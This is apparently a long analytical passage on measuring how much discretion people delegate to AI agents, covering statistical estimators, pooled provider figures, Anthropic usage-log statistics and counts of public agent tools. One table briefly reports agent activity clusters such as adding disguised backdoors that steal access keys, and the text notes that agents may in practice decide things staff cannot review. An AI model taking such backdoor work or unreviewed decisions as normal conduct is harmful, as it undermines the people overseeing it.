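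The result is unbiased even if the model is consistently too generous or too strict. What matters for precision is how much its errors vary from one deployment to the next. If n is the number of deployments that people check and N is the number that only the model scores, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the machine scores / N)

With a million machine scores, the term with N is close to zero. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, as the scores for laws did, 500 human scores alone give a margin of error of 0.014. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08, the combined method reduces the margin to 0.007. Without the model, people would have to score 2,000 deployments to reach the same precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that if the model's scores explain 75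 percent of the variation in human scores, people need to check about 75 percent fewer cases.

A poor model can make the estimate less precise than human scores alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that multiplies the machine scores by a factor λ, which statisticians can set near zero if the model helps little. They can also give high-stakes or ambiguous deployments a higher chance of human review. To account for the unequal chances, they would divide each human correction by the chance that people would check that deployment, as *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) does.

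Human checks go out of date, though, and this affects the two methods differently. In the example above, Claude flagged 0.8 percent of actions, 0.42 points more than the true rate of 0.38 percent. Suppose the true rate later rises to 5 percent and Claude's assumed error rates stay the same. Claude would then flag 4.5 percent of actions. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the old 0.42 points and give 4.1 percent, which is too low, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 5 percent. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where prediction-powered inference became biased when the true rate differed between the checked sample and the new data.

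That favours the older formula if the checks are old, but that formula works only if the error rates stay constant, which is also doubtful when agents take on new kinds of work. Checking a fresh random sample every period would make either method valid. Dobi and colleagues estimate Pinterest's error rates from random subsamples of the items the system already selects, so the checked items resemble the ones it measures.

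For agents, the main obstacle is likely to be privacy. Anthropic cannot manually inspect the customer data behind its study, so it validated Claude's labels on internal data where it could. Anthropic's staff may use agents quite differently from a hospital or a bank, so error rates from internal data may not apply to those customers. A panel of customers who agree to let people read some of their agents' sessions would help, particularly if some of them were in the high-stakes stratum.

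### Deployments missing from the frame

None of these methods can correct for deployments that had no chance of being selected. The sampling frame is the list or stream from which statisticians draw the sample, and no single frame comes close to covering all the agents in a society. A provider's logs cover only agents that use its models. When firms run agents on their own computers with open-weight models, which anyone can download, no AI provider has a record of the calls. Firms also build in-house agents that use several providers, so each provider has a record of only part of the agent's work.

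Services that route customers' requests to AI providers offer a partial view across companies. OpenRouter, for example, publishes aggregated usage trends. But these services have no record of requests sent directly to providers, and the developers who use them may differ from other customers, such as a bank that has a contract with one provider.

Firms also decide which of their figures to publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says there is "no independent source to corroborate" what AI companies release. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which analyses real AI conversations on a public platform. An outside collection like this can reveal errors in the companies' figures, though its conversations are not a random sample either.

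Missing deployments could leave the average for the whole society very uncertain. Suppose providers' logs cover deployments with 70 percent of the total weight, and these average 0.25. The rest could average anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average lies between 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and 0.175 + 0.3 = 0.475. If a survey of firms showed that the missing deployments averaged between 0.1 and 0.5, the range would shrink to between 0.205 and 0.325. That range is still wider than most year-to-year changes anyone would want to detect.

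The gap in the sampling frame will probably change over time, because firms may move agents from a provider to their own computers to save money or protect data. A steady gap might leave the trend roughly right, but these moves would lower the total in the providers' logs without any agent losing discretion. Publishing an estimate of coverage with every figure would at least warn readers about this.

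### Pooling figures without sharing records

Providers can produce a joint figure without exchanging customers' records. Each can calculate its own Σ wᵢdᵢ and Σ wᵢ and send those two numbers to a statistical office, which can calculate the joint total and average from them. If providers sent a separate pair of numbers for each stratum, the office could also see whether the high-stakes agents were changing differently from the rest.

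Even two numbers may be commercially sensitive, and random numbers can hide them. Suppose three providers have totals of 120, 340 and 90. Each pair of providers privately agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its total and the other subtracts:

| Provider | True total | Adjustments | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | + 57 + 210 | 387 |
| B | 340 | − 57 + 33 | 316 |
| C | 90 | − 210 − 33 | −153 |
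| Sum | 550 | 0 | 550 |

The office learns the correct sum but none of the three true totals. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) proposes a more general system of this kind, in which each participant runs an agreed calculation on its own data and only the combined result is visible. The protection is weaker in a market with few providers. If only A and B took part, each could subtract its own total from the published sum to find the other's.

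Companies already pool some confidential figures about AI through a trusted intermediary. The AI Spend Index, from Stanford's computer science department, collects figures from companies and has publicly committed to how it will handle them. Contributors can see one another's rows under pseudonyms, and the public sees only the overall distribution. The project holds company names and other identifying details, so participants have to trust it more than they would an office that received only masked totals.

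Other arrangements suggest that wider pooling is possible. Businesses that signed an AI adoption agreement with the UK government have committed to share aggregated data on their AI use with its AI Economics Institute, which could help cover in-house agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect attempts to copy their models. This benefits each of them directly. Sharing usage statistics would not, so providers may need a legal duty or pressure from customers to do it.

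Privacy rules can remove the cases that a stakes-weighted series needs most. Anthropic leaves out clusters of similar actions if too few customers perform them, so a handful of agents controlling power stations might never reach the minimum. Providers calculating a pooled total could merge small groups into a broader high-stakes band instead of dropping them. They would also have to use the same scoring rules and count an agent only once if it uses several companies' models. The statistical office could check the scoring by giving every provider the same set of invented transcripts and comparing the results.

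### Keeping the series comparable

A series can shift because of when its samples were taken. Earlier reports in Anthropic's Economic Index each used about a week of data, and the March report (Anthropic, 2026) covered 5 to 12 February. Coursework made up 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations in that report, down from 19 percent in the previous one. According to PPC Land, the week overlapped with academic breaks in several countries. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points where students were on holiday and by 5 points where they were not, so the breaks account for a good part of the overall fall.

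Anthropic has since switched to sampling conversations every day. This picks up events that a single week would miss or exaggerate, such as tax questions, which were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. It also makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones. A good way to connect them would be to calculate the new figures twice, once from all the daily data and once from only the calendar dates that the old weeks covered. The difference would show how much of any apparent trend came from the choice of week.

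New classifiers cause a harder problem. Statisticians could run both classifiers for a month and link the old figures to the new ones, as Statistics Canada does with its crime weights, but linking can badly distort a rare event. Suppose a new classifier has the same sensitivity as the old one, 0.80, but wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of reversible actions instead of 0.5 percent:

| | True rate | Old classifier | New classifier | Old figure after linking |
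|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 0.10% | 0.58% | Not in use | 0.29% |
| Overlap month | 0.38% | 0.80% | 0.40% | 0.40% |

The true rate has almost quadrupled, but the linked series rises by only about 40 percent. Multiplying the old figures by a ratio shrinks the real flags along with the false ones, whereas the new classifier removes mostly false ones. Correcting each classifier's figures for its own error rates would recover both true rates and make linking unnecessary.

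If old transcripts still exist, statisticians can run the new classifier on them. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar practice at Pinterest. When an estimate jumps unexpectedly, staff label the same sample again and send the most influential items to experts. If they find the labeller was at fault, they recalculate the affected days. Customers' privacy may prevent AI providers from keeping transcripts for years, but even a small archive from customers who consent would let statisticians compare the old and new classifiers.

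New products need different treatment because they can bring in agents that did not exist before. Anthropic notes that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long agent tasks instead of conversations. A series limited to chat would miss that growth, but adding the new products all at once would make the series jump. Statisticians could publish the series with both the old and new scopes for a year to show how much of the change comes from newly covered products.

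Revised figures can also damage trust. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that Sonderling, a US Labor Department official, said a large downward revision of job figures had hurt the credibility of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The revision came out after the 2024 election, which made it easier to suspect a political motive. A series on AI agents would probably attract similar suspicion, especially if AI companies supplied the data. Its publishers could set revision dates in advance and keep every earlier version online, with the reason for each change.

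## What providers' usage logs show

Most published figures on how much people leave to AI agents come from the companies that run the models. The most detailed source is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which uses two kinds of data. One is a sample of nearly a million API tool calls from thousands of customers, in which researchers can see each call only on its own. The other is sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers can follow these from start to finish, but people use Claude Code almost entirely for software work.

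### How long agents work before stopping

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes.

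The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that it came not only from better models but also from regular users coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. That seems plausible, but the length of a turn is a poor measure of discretion. Turns get shorter when the model is faster or the agent divides a job among sub-agents, though neither change takes any decisions away from the agent. A slow software test makes a turn longer, although the agent decides nothing while it waits.

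The later dip may have more to do with who was using Claude Code. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users made as many turns as the existing users but no long ones, the longest 0.1 percent of all turns would be the longest 0.2 percent of the existing users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would then fall to the existing users' 99.8th, even if those users worked exactly as before. Anthropic also suggests that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

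### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval to let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40 percent.

This may be the study's most useful result because it can be used directly in the discretion score. Suppose a coding agent makes 70 percent of the decisions on a list and is subject to four of ten constraint types, including approval. Its score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42. Turning on auto-approval leaves three constraints and raises the score to 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49. The difference is smaller if users were already approving everything unread.

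Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions don't affect the score, because users could always interrupt. But they reduce the discretion the agent exercises, so experienced users take back some of the extra discretion they grant.

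Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. This seems to contradict the rise in interruptions, but that rise was measured per turn. If users interrupt 9 percent of turns, a session with 60 turns has 5.4 interruptions and one with 37 turns has 3.3, so the fall could come partly from shorter sessions. A time series should use the same denominator throughout, and preferably include both rates.

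Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35 percent of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. When an agent asks the user to make a choice it was allowed to make itself, it exercises less discretion than its permissions suggest. A new model that asked fewer questions would exercise more discretion, even if its users changed nothing.

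### Safeguards and risk across Anthropic's customers

In the API sample, 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls.

Claude made these judgments from the context of each call, as it did when it flagged 0.8 percent of actions as irreversible. Anthropic checked some of them and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73 percent is probably too high. If one in ten of those labels were wrong, the true figure would be about 66 percent. But customers may also review an agent's work later in their own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.

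Like a yes-or-no count of laws that delegate, the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how constrained each agent is. An agent with one spending cap counts the same as an agent under nine kinds of constraint. Claude could instead record which constraints from a fixed list apply to each call, which would give an estimate of the constraint ratio, f, with little extra work.

Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If agents take on harder work, the overall figure will fall even when people supervise each kind of task as closely as before.

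Alongside its autonomy ratings, Claude rated each call for risk on the same 10-point scale. A risk of 1 means that nothing bad happens if the action goes wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent is following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means that it is operating independently. These are the averages for some of the clusters:

| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
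|---|---|---|
| Adding disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. The backdoors in the first row may well have been part of a security test, since Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters are evaluations. Anthropic also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. A rise in dangerous-looking calls could therefore simply mean that companies were testing their agents more.

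The last row shows that autonomy in this sense differs from discretion. An agent that checks every few minutes whether a server is running needs no supervision, so it gets an 8. But it probably has very little to decide, like the agent that files invoices under the sender's name. A series based on these ratings could rise just because firms automated thousands of routine checks.

The low risk ratings are also averages over single calls. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that independent groups, including researchers at Stanford and Oxford, analyzed about 250,000 conversations. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that most actions are low-risk, because a consequential task can consist mostly of low-risk calls. For example, if an agent read 99 files and then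 made one large payment, only 1 percent of its calls would be risky.

### The directive share

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closest to measuring delegation repeatedly over time. Its best-known figure is the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands Claude a complete task. In the September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel and colleagues found that this share had risen from 27 to 39 percent, which they describe as users entrusting Claude with more autonomy.

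Some of the rise may reflect a change in tasks. In the same edition, the share of use for writing new programs rose by 4.5 percentage points, while the share for debugging fell by 2.9. If people usually ask for a new program with a single request but fix bugs through a long exchange, the directive share would rise even if they handled each kind of task as before. The report suggests another explanation, that users may have been getting more of what they wanted from a single exchange.

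The trend seems to reverse in the January 2026 edition. Anthropic found that "augmentation", in which people learn, get feedback or work on a task with Claude, had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. Automated use still dominated the API, as one would expect when software sends the requests.

Automation, the opposite of augmentation, is a broader category than directive use. It also includes feedback loops, in which the user asks for an email, for example, and then tells Claude to make it more casual. If directive conversations rose from 30 to 36 percent while feedback loops fell from 20 to 12 percent, automation would drop from 50 to 48 percent, even though users were handing over whole tasks in a larger share of conversations. Tracing the trend across editions therefore requires keeping the automation and directive figures separate.

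For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic calculated the automation share for about 9,700 survey respondents. These were fairly regular users who had chosen to respond, so their average is not comparable with earlier figures for all Claude.ai conversations.

Poleg's *AI at Work* uses the index's data releases to track automation as a share of workplace conversations with Claude. Automation includes both directive conversations and feedback loops throughout the series, and the latest observation is from September 2025. Poleg warns against applying the results to all workers or AI systems.

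Even if its definition stayed the same, the directive share would be a weak measure of discretion. "Translate this document" is a directive request, but the original text largely determines the result, and the June edition puts translation among the outputs that leave Claude the least autonomy. Someone who exchanges twenty messages with Claude about a new website may leave far more to its judgment.

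### A rating of what is left to Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic added five measures to its Economic Index, including how much autonomy people give Claude. In the June edition, the scale runs from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Apps, games and presentations get high ratings because there are many ways to make them, while calculations and translations get low ones. This scale comes closer to measuring discretion than the ratings from the API study, in which a routine server check scored 8 out of 10.

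Anthropic used the scale to compare its products. On average, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people were making, and the other two thirds, or 0.25 points, came from people delegating more on the same kind of work. For example, when people made blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt.

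Better models don't explain all of this difference, and the product seems to matter more than the model. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions and only 10 percent of conversations in the other products. But among conversations that used the less capable Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

Suppose Claude Code's share of sessions grew from 20 to 50 percent, with no change within any product. The average rating would rise by 0.3 × 0.37, or 0.11 points. About 0.07 of that would come from people delegating more of the same work. For example, someone who used to guide a blog post through 13 rounds and now sends one prompt has left more decisions to Claude. A series on discretion should count those 0.07 points in full, even though they come from a change in the mix of products.

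Like the 10-point ratings, this scale only ranks sessions. Claude assigns the ratings, and Claude Code transcripts look very different from chats. Having people rate a few hundred sessions from each product would help show whether Claude gives higher ratings to any session with a long run of tool calls.

### Agent hours

Other figures measure how much work agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff logged six times as many hours as the staff did. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

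News reports often compare the August figure with one from March, when agent hours first overtook human hours. According to a Chinese account, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the August figure covers only agents that employees direct, while the March figure also includes agents that run on their own. Since employee-directed agents can't have logged more hours in March than all agents combined, their hours per employee hour must have grown at least sixfold in about five months.

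A ratio of 6 to 1 means that agents work 86 percent of all hours, but they don't necessarily hold 86 percent of the discretion. If an agent's hour scored 0.1 for discretion and an employee's scored 0.8, agents would hold 0.6 of every 1.4 units, or 43 percent. Nobody has published scores for either group. The hours are also hard to compare, because an agent may write more code in one hour than an engineer does in a day.

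A series should also avoid counting the time agents spend waiting for a person as work. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this waiting took up about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. If it were counted, an agent left with an unanswered question overnight would seem to have worked all night.

The waiting suggests that people still make many decisions, but they may not be able to keep doing so. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If they read only part of it, the agents may in practice be deciding things that staff are supposed to check.

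On a similar measure, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Anthropic's figure is six times as high, but this doesn't show that its researchers delegate six times as much, because the companies may define their units differently. If an agent-workday meant 24 hours and a human one meant eight, for example, OpenAI's figure would be 9.3 hours of agent work per human hour. The companies would have to agree on a definition before anyone could combine their figures.

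The hours are also a poor measure of which decisions agents make. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The number of agent-workdays could rise tenfold while people kept making those decisions.

### Capacity to run agents

Both companies are far ahead of most employers in using agents, so their growth rates are a poor guide to society as a whole. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the agent use of OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. If use kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

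The world's chips could not support such growth everywhere. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates how much agent work the world's AI chips could run. Li works for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. The chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from chips running agents better than their raw speed would suggest. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives this difference as the reason for building the index of chip performance that Li uses.

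Computing capacity sets only an upper limit on agent use, because chips can sit idle or be used for ordinary chatbot questions. The limit also depends heavily on which models the agents use. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The estimate would still be a useful check on a society-wide total. If measured use grew much faster than capacity for several years, either the measure was wrong or chips had previously been idle or used for other work.

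### New users and growing trust

The mix of people who use agents is changing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest outside software development. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports over 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of whom were "knowledge workers" rather than developers.

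New users can hide a rise in trust. Suppose half of all sessions come from beginners, who use auto-approval 20 percent of the time, and half from experienced users, who use it 40 percent of the time. The overall rate is 30 percent. A year later, both groups trust the agent more and their rates are 23 and 43 percent. But beginners now account for three quarters of sessions, so the overall rate is

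0.75 × 23 + 0.25 × 43 = 28 percent

The published figure has fallen, even though both groups have become more willing to let the agent act alone. With the new rates and the old mix of users, the figure would be 33 percent, which reflects only the change in trust.

Holding the mix of experience levels constant is a good start, but it doesn't prove that people come to trust agents by using them. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning, while more cautious people gave up early. Experienced users may also just have got around to changing the default setting. *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job* (Urwin, 2026) reports a later Economic Index finding that experienced users succeed more often than newcomers at automating tasks. Experienced users may therefore grant more autonomy because they have learned how to use it well.

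Following the same people over time would distinguish between these explanations. A later study by Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The average of 1.7 sessions per person is too low to show how most individuals changed. But Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, so it could sample a few thousand users and include their sessions from every month.

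Comparisons over time should hold gender and country fixed as well as experience. In the June survey, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after Anthropic accounted for their occupations. Women were 12 percent of the respondents. If their share of users rose from 12 to 40 percent, the average automation share would fall by 0.28 × 7.3, or about 2 points, without anyone delegating less. Earlier editions found that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, so the average would rise if those countries' share of users grew.

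Heavier use can look like trust too. Johnston and colleagues estimate how long each Codex task would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one task of over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. Suppose one request in 1,000 is that long. The chance that a user with n requests sends at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 1.0 percent for 10 requests and 9.5 percent for 100. The share would rise almost tenfold even though requests had not become any longer on average. It seems unlikely that the typical user's requests increased that much, so much of the rise is probably real. The proportion of all requests that take over eight hours would be easier to interpret.

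Each week, more than 10 percent of Codex users also managed three or more agents at once. This probably reduces the attention each agent gets, which is a sign of less supervision, but it doesn't measure what the agents are allowed to decide.

### What models can do and what people let them do

A society could leave more to agents because the agents have improved or because people have loosened the limits on them. The organisation METR estimates a model's capability by its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic quoted a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, alongside its finding that the longest turns in Claude Code lasted 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

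The conclusion may be right, but those two numbers give it little support. Five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while Claude ran for 42 minutes. If Claude did a five-hour task in ten minutes, a ten-minute turn would use its full capability. Anthropic itself warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, partly because METR's tests have no users who interrupt and no real consequences.

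The 0.26-point gap between products on the same model is better evidence. People gave Sonnet less discretion in chat and Cowork, so at least some of the limits on what agents decide come from users and products rather than from what the models can do.

Comparing capability with practice requires measuring both in human working time. The eight-hour Codex requests are measured this way, as are the tasks in the January Economic Index, where Anthropic (2026) found that Claude succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours in the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. The Claude.ai figure is so high partly because users can correct Claude as they go and choose which tasks to bring. They soon learn to avoid tasks it might fail, which a benchmark would include.

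Holding the model fixed would help separate the two causes. Suppose a group of users keeps the same model for three months, and the group's average autonomy rating on the same kinds of work rises from 2.8 to 3.0. That rise comes from the users or the product, since the model hasn't changed. If the rating then rises to 3.2 in the month after the group switches to a new model, the new model probably caused most of the second rise. The comparison would have to start soon after each release, because providers withdraw old models and enthusiasts tend to switch first.

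### Figures that could enter a series now

None of these figures is a discretion score for a deployment, but several could supply part of one:

| Figure | Possible use | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval rate | One constraint in f | Varies with users' experience |
| Safeguards and human involvement | Several constraints in f | Claude overestimates human involvement |
| Directive share | Rough guide to r | Ignores how much there is to decide |
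| Five-point autonomy rating | Stand-in for d | Gives only an order |
| Length of turns | None on its own | Depends on the model's speed |
| Agent hours | Weights | Companies define them differently |
| Inference capacity | Ceiling on growth in use | Includes unused chips |

Anthropic could start publishing the auto-approval rate every month now, for users at the same level of experience, and other makers of coding agents could do the same if their products have a similar setting. The rate covers only one constraint, but its meaning is clear. The five-point rating is the best candidate for the main line because it covers many kinds of work and measures how much is left to Claude's judgment. Each new classifier would need to re-rate a fixed set of old sessions.

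An accurate measure of discretion matters less for the total given to agents than for the average per agent hour. If agent hours grow sixfold and the average score falls or rises by a tenth, the total grows 5.4-fold or 6.6-fold, so people have left much more to agents either way. But the same uncertainty leaves unclear whether the average rose or fell. Providers could therefore start tracking a rough total fairly soon, once they agree on what an agent hour is, but the average will need much better scores.

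Outside researchers can already check some of these figures with records from customers. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures turns in Claude Code using activity records from companies that use it, and links them to those companies' work on GitHub. Jellyfish sells software to engineering departments, so its customers are not a random sample of firms. But a statistical office could ask a representative panel of firms for the same kind of records, which could cover agents from several providers and agents on the firms' own computers.

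## Public repositories, registers and company disclosures

Researchers can learn something about agents from public sources, without records from AI providers or their customers. Developers publish many of the tools and instructions that agents use, and the US government publishes a list of AI systems at its civilian agencies. These sources cover agents that run on many companies' models, and outsiders can check research based on these sources.

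### Tools that agents can download

The 177,436 tools in Stein's study all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, writes a small program called an MCP server. The server offers tools, such as one that reads appointments and one that adds them. Any agent that supports the standard can use these tools. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates, servers with no stars from users and entries that did not clearly describe any tools, which left 19,388 servers.

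Claude then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. People who sorted samples of the tools themselves agreed with Claude 81 percent of the time. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from the main registries for JavaScript and Python software. These are the shares for the whole period from November 2024 to February 2026:

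| Type | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for concert tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27 percent at the start of the period to 65 percent at the end. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent. Most of the rise came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

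Total downloads grew far more than action tools' share of them. Monthly downloads of all servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Even if every download in January 2025 had been of an action tool, downloads of action tools would have grown more than a hundredfold.

The exact shares depend on how Stein counts. The registries record downloads of servers, so he treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. If people downloaded a search server with one perception tool 800 times and a browser server with nine action tools 200 times, action tools would account for 1,800 of 2,600 uses, or 69 percent, even though the browser server had only a fifth of the downloads. The action share could therefore rise just because popular browser servers have many tools.

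Stein's figures probably understate the rise because he recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. If a server began with tools for reading data and added action tools later, his figures count the action tools as if they had been there from the start.

### Stakes and payments

Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, according to the occupational ratings that Stein uses for stakes. But an occupation's stakes explain only about 3 percent of the variation in how many action tools it has, so developers don't seem to consistently avoid high-stakes work. Finance has more action tools than the overall pattern predicts. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools usually do the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

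Stein also had Claude rate each server from 0 to 4 for what it can do with payments. Level 1 servers only show information, such as past payments. Level 2 servers can create a payment request, level 3 servers can pay through a company such as PayPal, and level 4 servers can pay directly, for instance in cryptocurrency. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

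The number of payment servers rose 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment servers multiplied because MCP was growing quickly rather than because developers were turning to payments in particular.

The ratings, which Stein calls a measure of payment autonomy, describe the tool and not the freedom of the agent that uses it. A company could connect its agent to a level 4 wallet and still have a person approve every transfer. The ratings also miss some ways to pay. Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent operate a computer, gets a 0 because it isn't designed for payments, although an agent may be able to use it to log in to a bank's website. As general-purpose tools like this spread, the count of payment servers will miss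 more of the payments that agents make.

The payment count was part of a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England aimed to detect trends in agents' payments early. Public tools seem well suited to this. An MCP server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official version followed in April, but surveys of regulated companies had still not picked up such wallets when Stein wrote. He recommends using tool counts to spot trends, then interviews and usage data to study them. Statisticians could also use the counts to decide which new kinds of agent belong in a high-stakes stratum before those agents become common.

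### What downloads leave out

Download counts record installations rather than tool calls, so a firm that installs a server once and uses it a million times adds one download, while a firm that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may add thousands. The counts also leave out private tools, servers that run remotely and most connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. Software and other IT tools make up 90 percent of downloads but about 80 percent of recorded uses on Smithery, so the download figures seem to lean towards developers.

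A series for one country would also require data on where agents are used. Stein has download locations for only 528 of the 11,174 servers with action tools. About half of those downloads came from the United States, but the location is that of the machine that downloaded the server, so a Leeds firm's agents would count as American if they ran in a data centre in Virginia.

A bigger problem is that tool data show what an agent can do, not how freely it may do it. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it. Suppose two dental clinics install the same server for ordering supplies, but one lets its agent place orders alone and the other has staff approve each order. Each clinic adds one download of an action tool, even though their discretion scores differ. The rise from 27 to 65 percent is good evidence that agents gained more ways to act, but average discretion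 could have gone up or down at the same time.

The count of public tools may also become less informative. AI agents helped create 62 percent of the new servers in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025. If agents start to build tools as they need them without publishing them, the count could fall while agents become able to do more.

### Instructions that people write for agents

Stein suggests that researchers could study skills to learn what agents do with general-purpose tools. A skill is a file containing a short description of a particular job, such as preparing a monthly sales report, and instructions for doing it. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) use skills to compare occupations. They argue that a skill is better evidence of delegation than a chat, because its author has made the effort to set out a task for an agent in advance.

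The researchers started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories, but could retrieve the contents of only about half. They then removed duplicates and files that had no instructions, had very short descriptions, were not in English, or were not about work. That left 887,568 skills, which they compared with 17,951 tasks in the O\*NET database.

For the comparison, a language model turned each skill's description and each task into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. An occupation's score on the resulting Agentic Adoption Index is

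index = Σ (importance of task t) × (average similarity of task t to all skills)

where the importance weights for each occupation add up to 1.

Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons lowest, at 0.041. The score is an average similarity between texts, so 0.191 doesn't mean that programmers delegate 19 percent of their work. Even unrelated texts usually share some words or ideas, which is why Lee and colleagues intend the score only for comparing occupations. Some of the ranking may also reflect wording. Industrial production managers score slightly higher than database administrators, perhaps because descriptions of planning and reviewing are similar for factory and office work.

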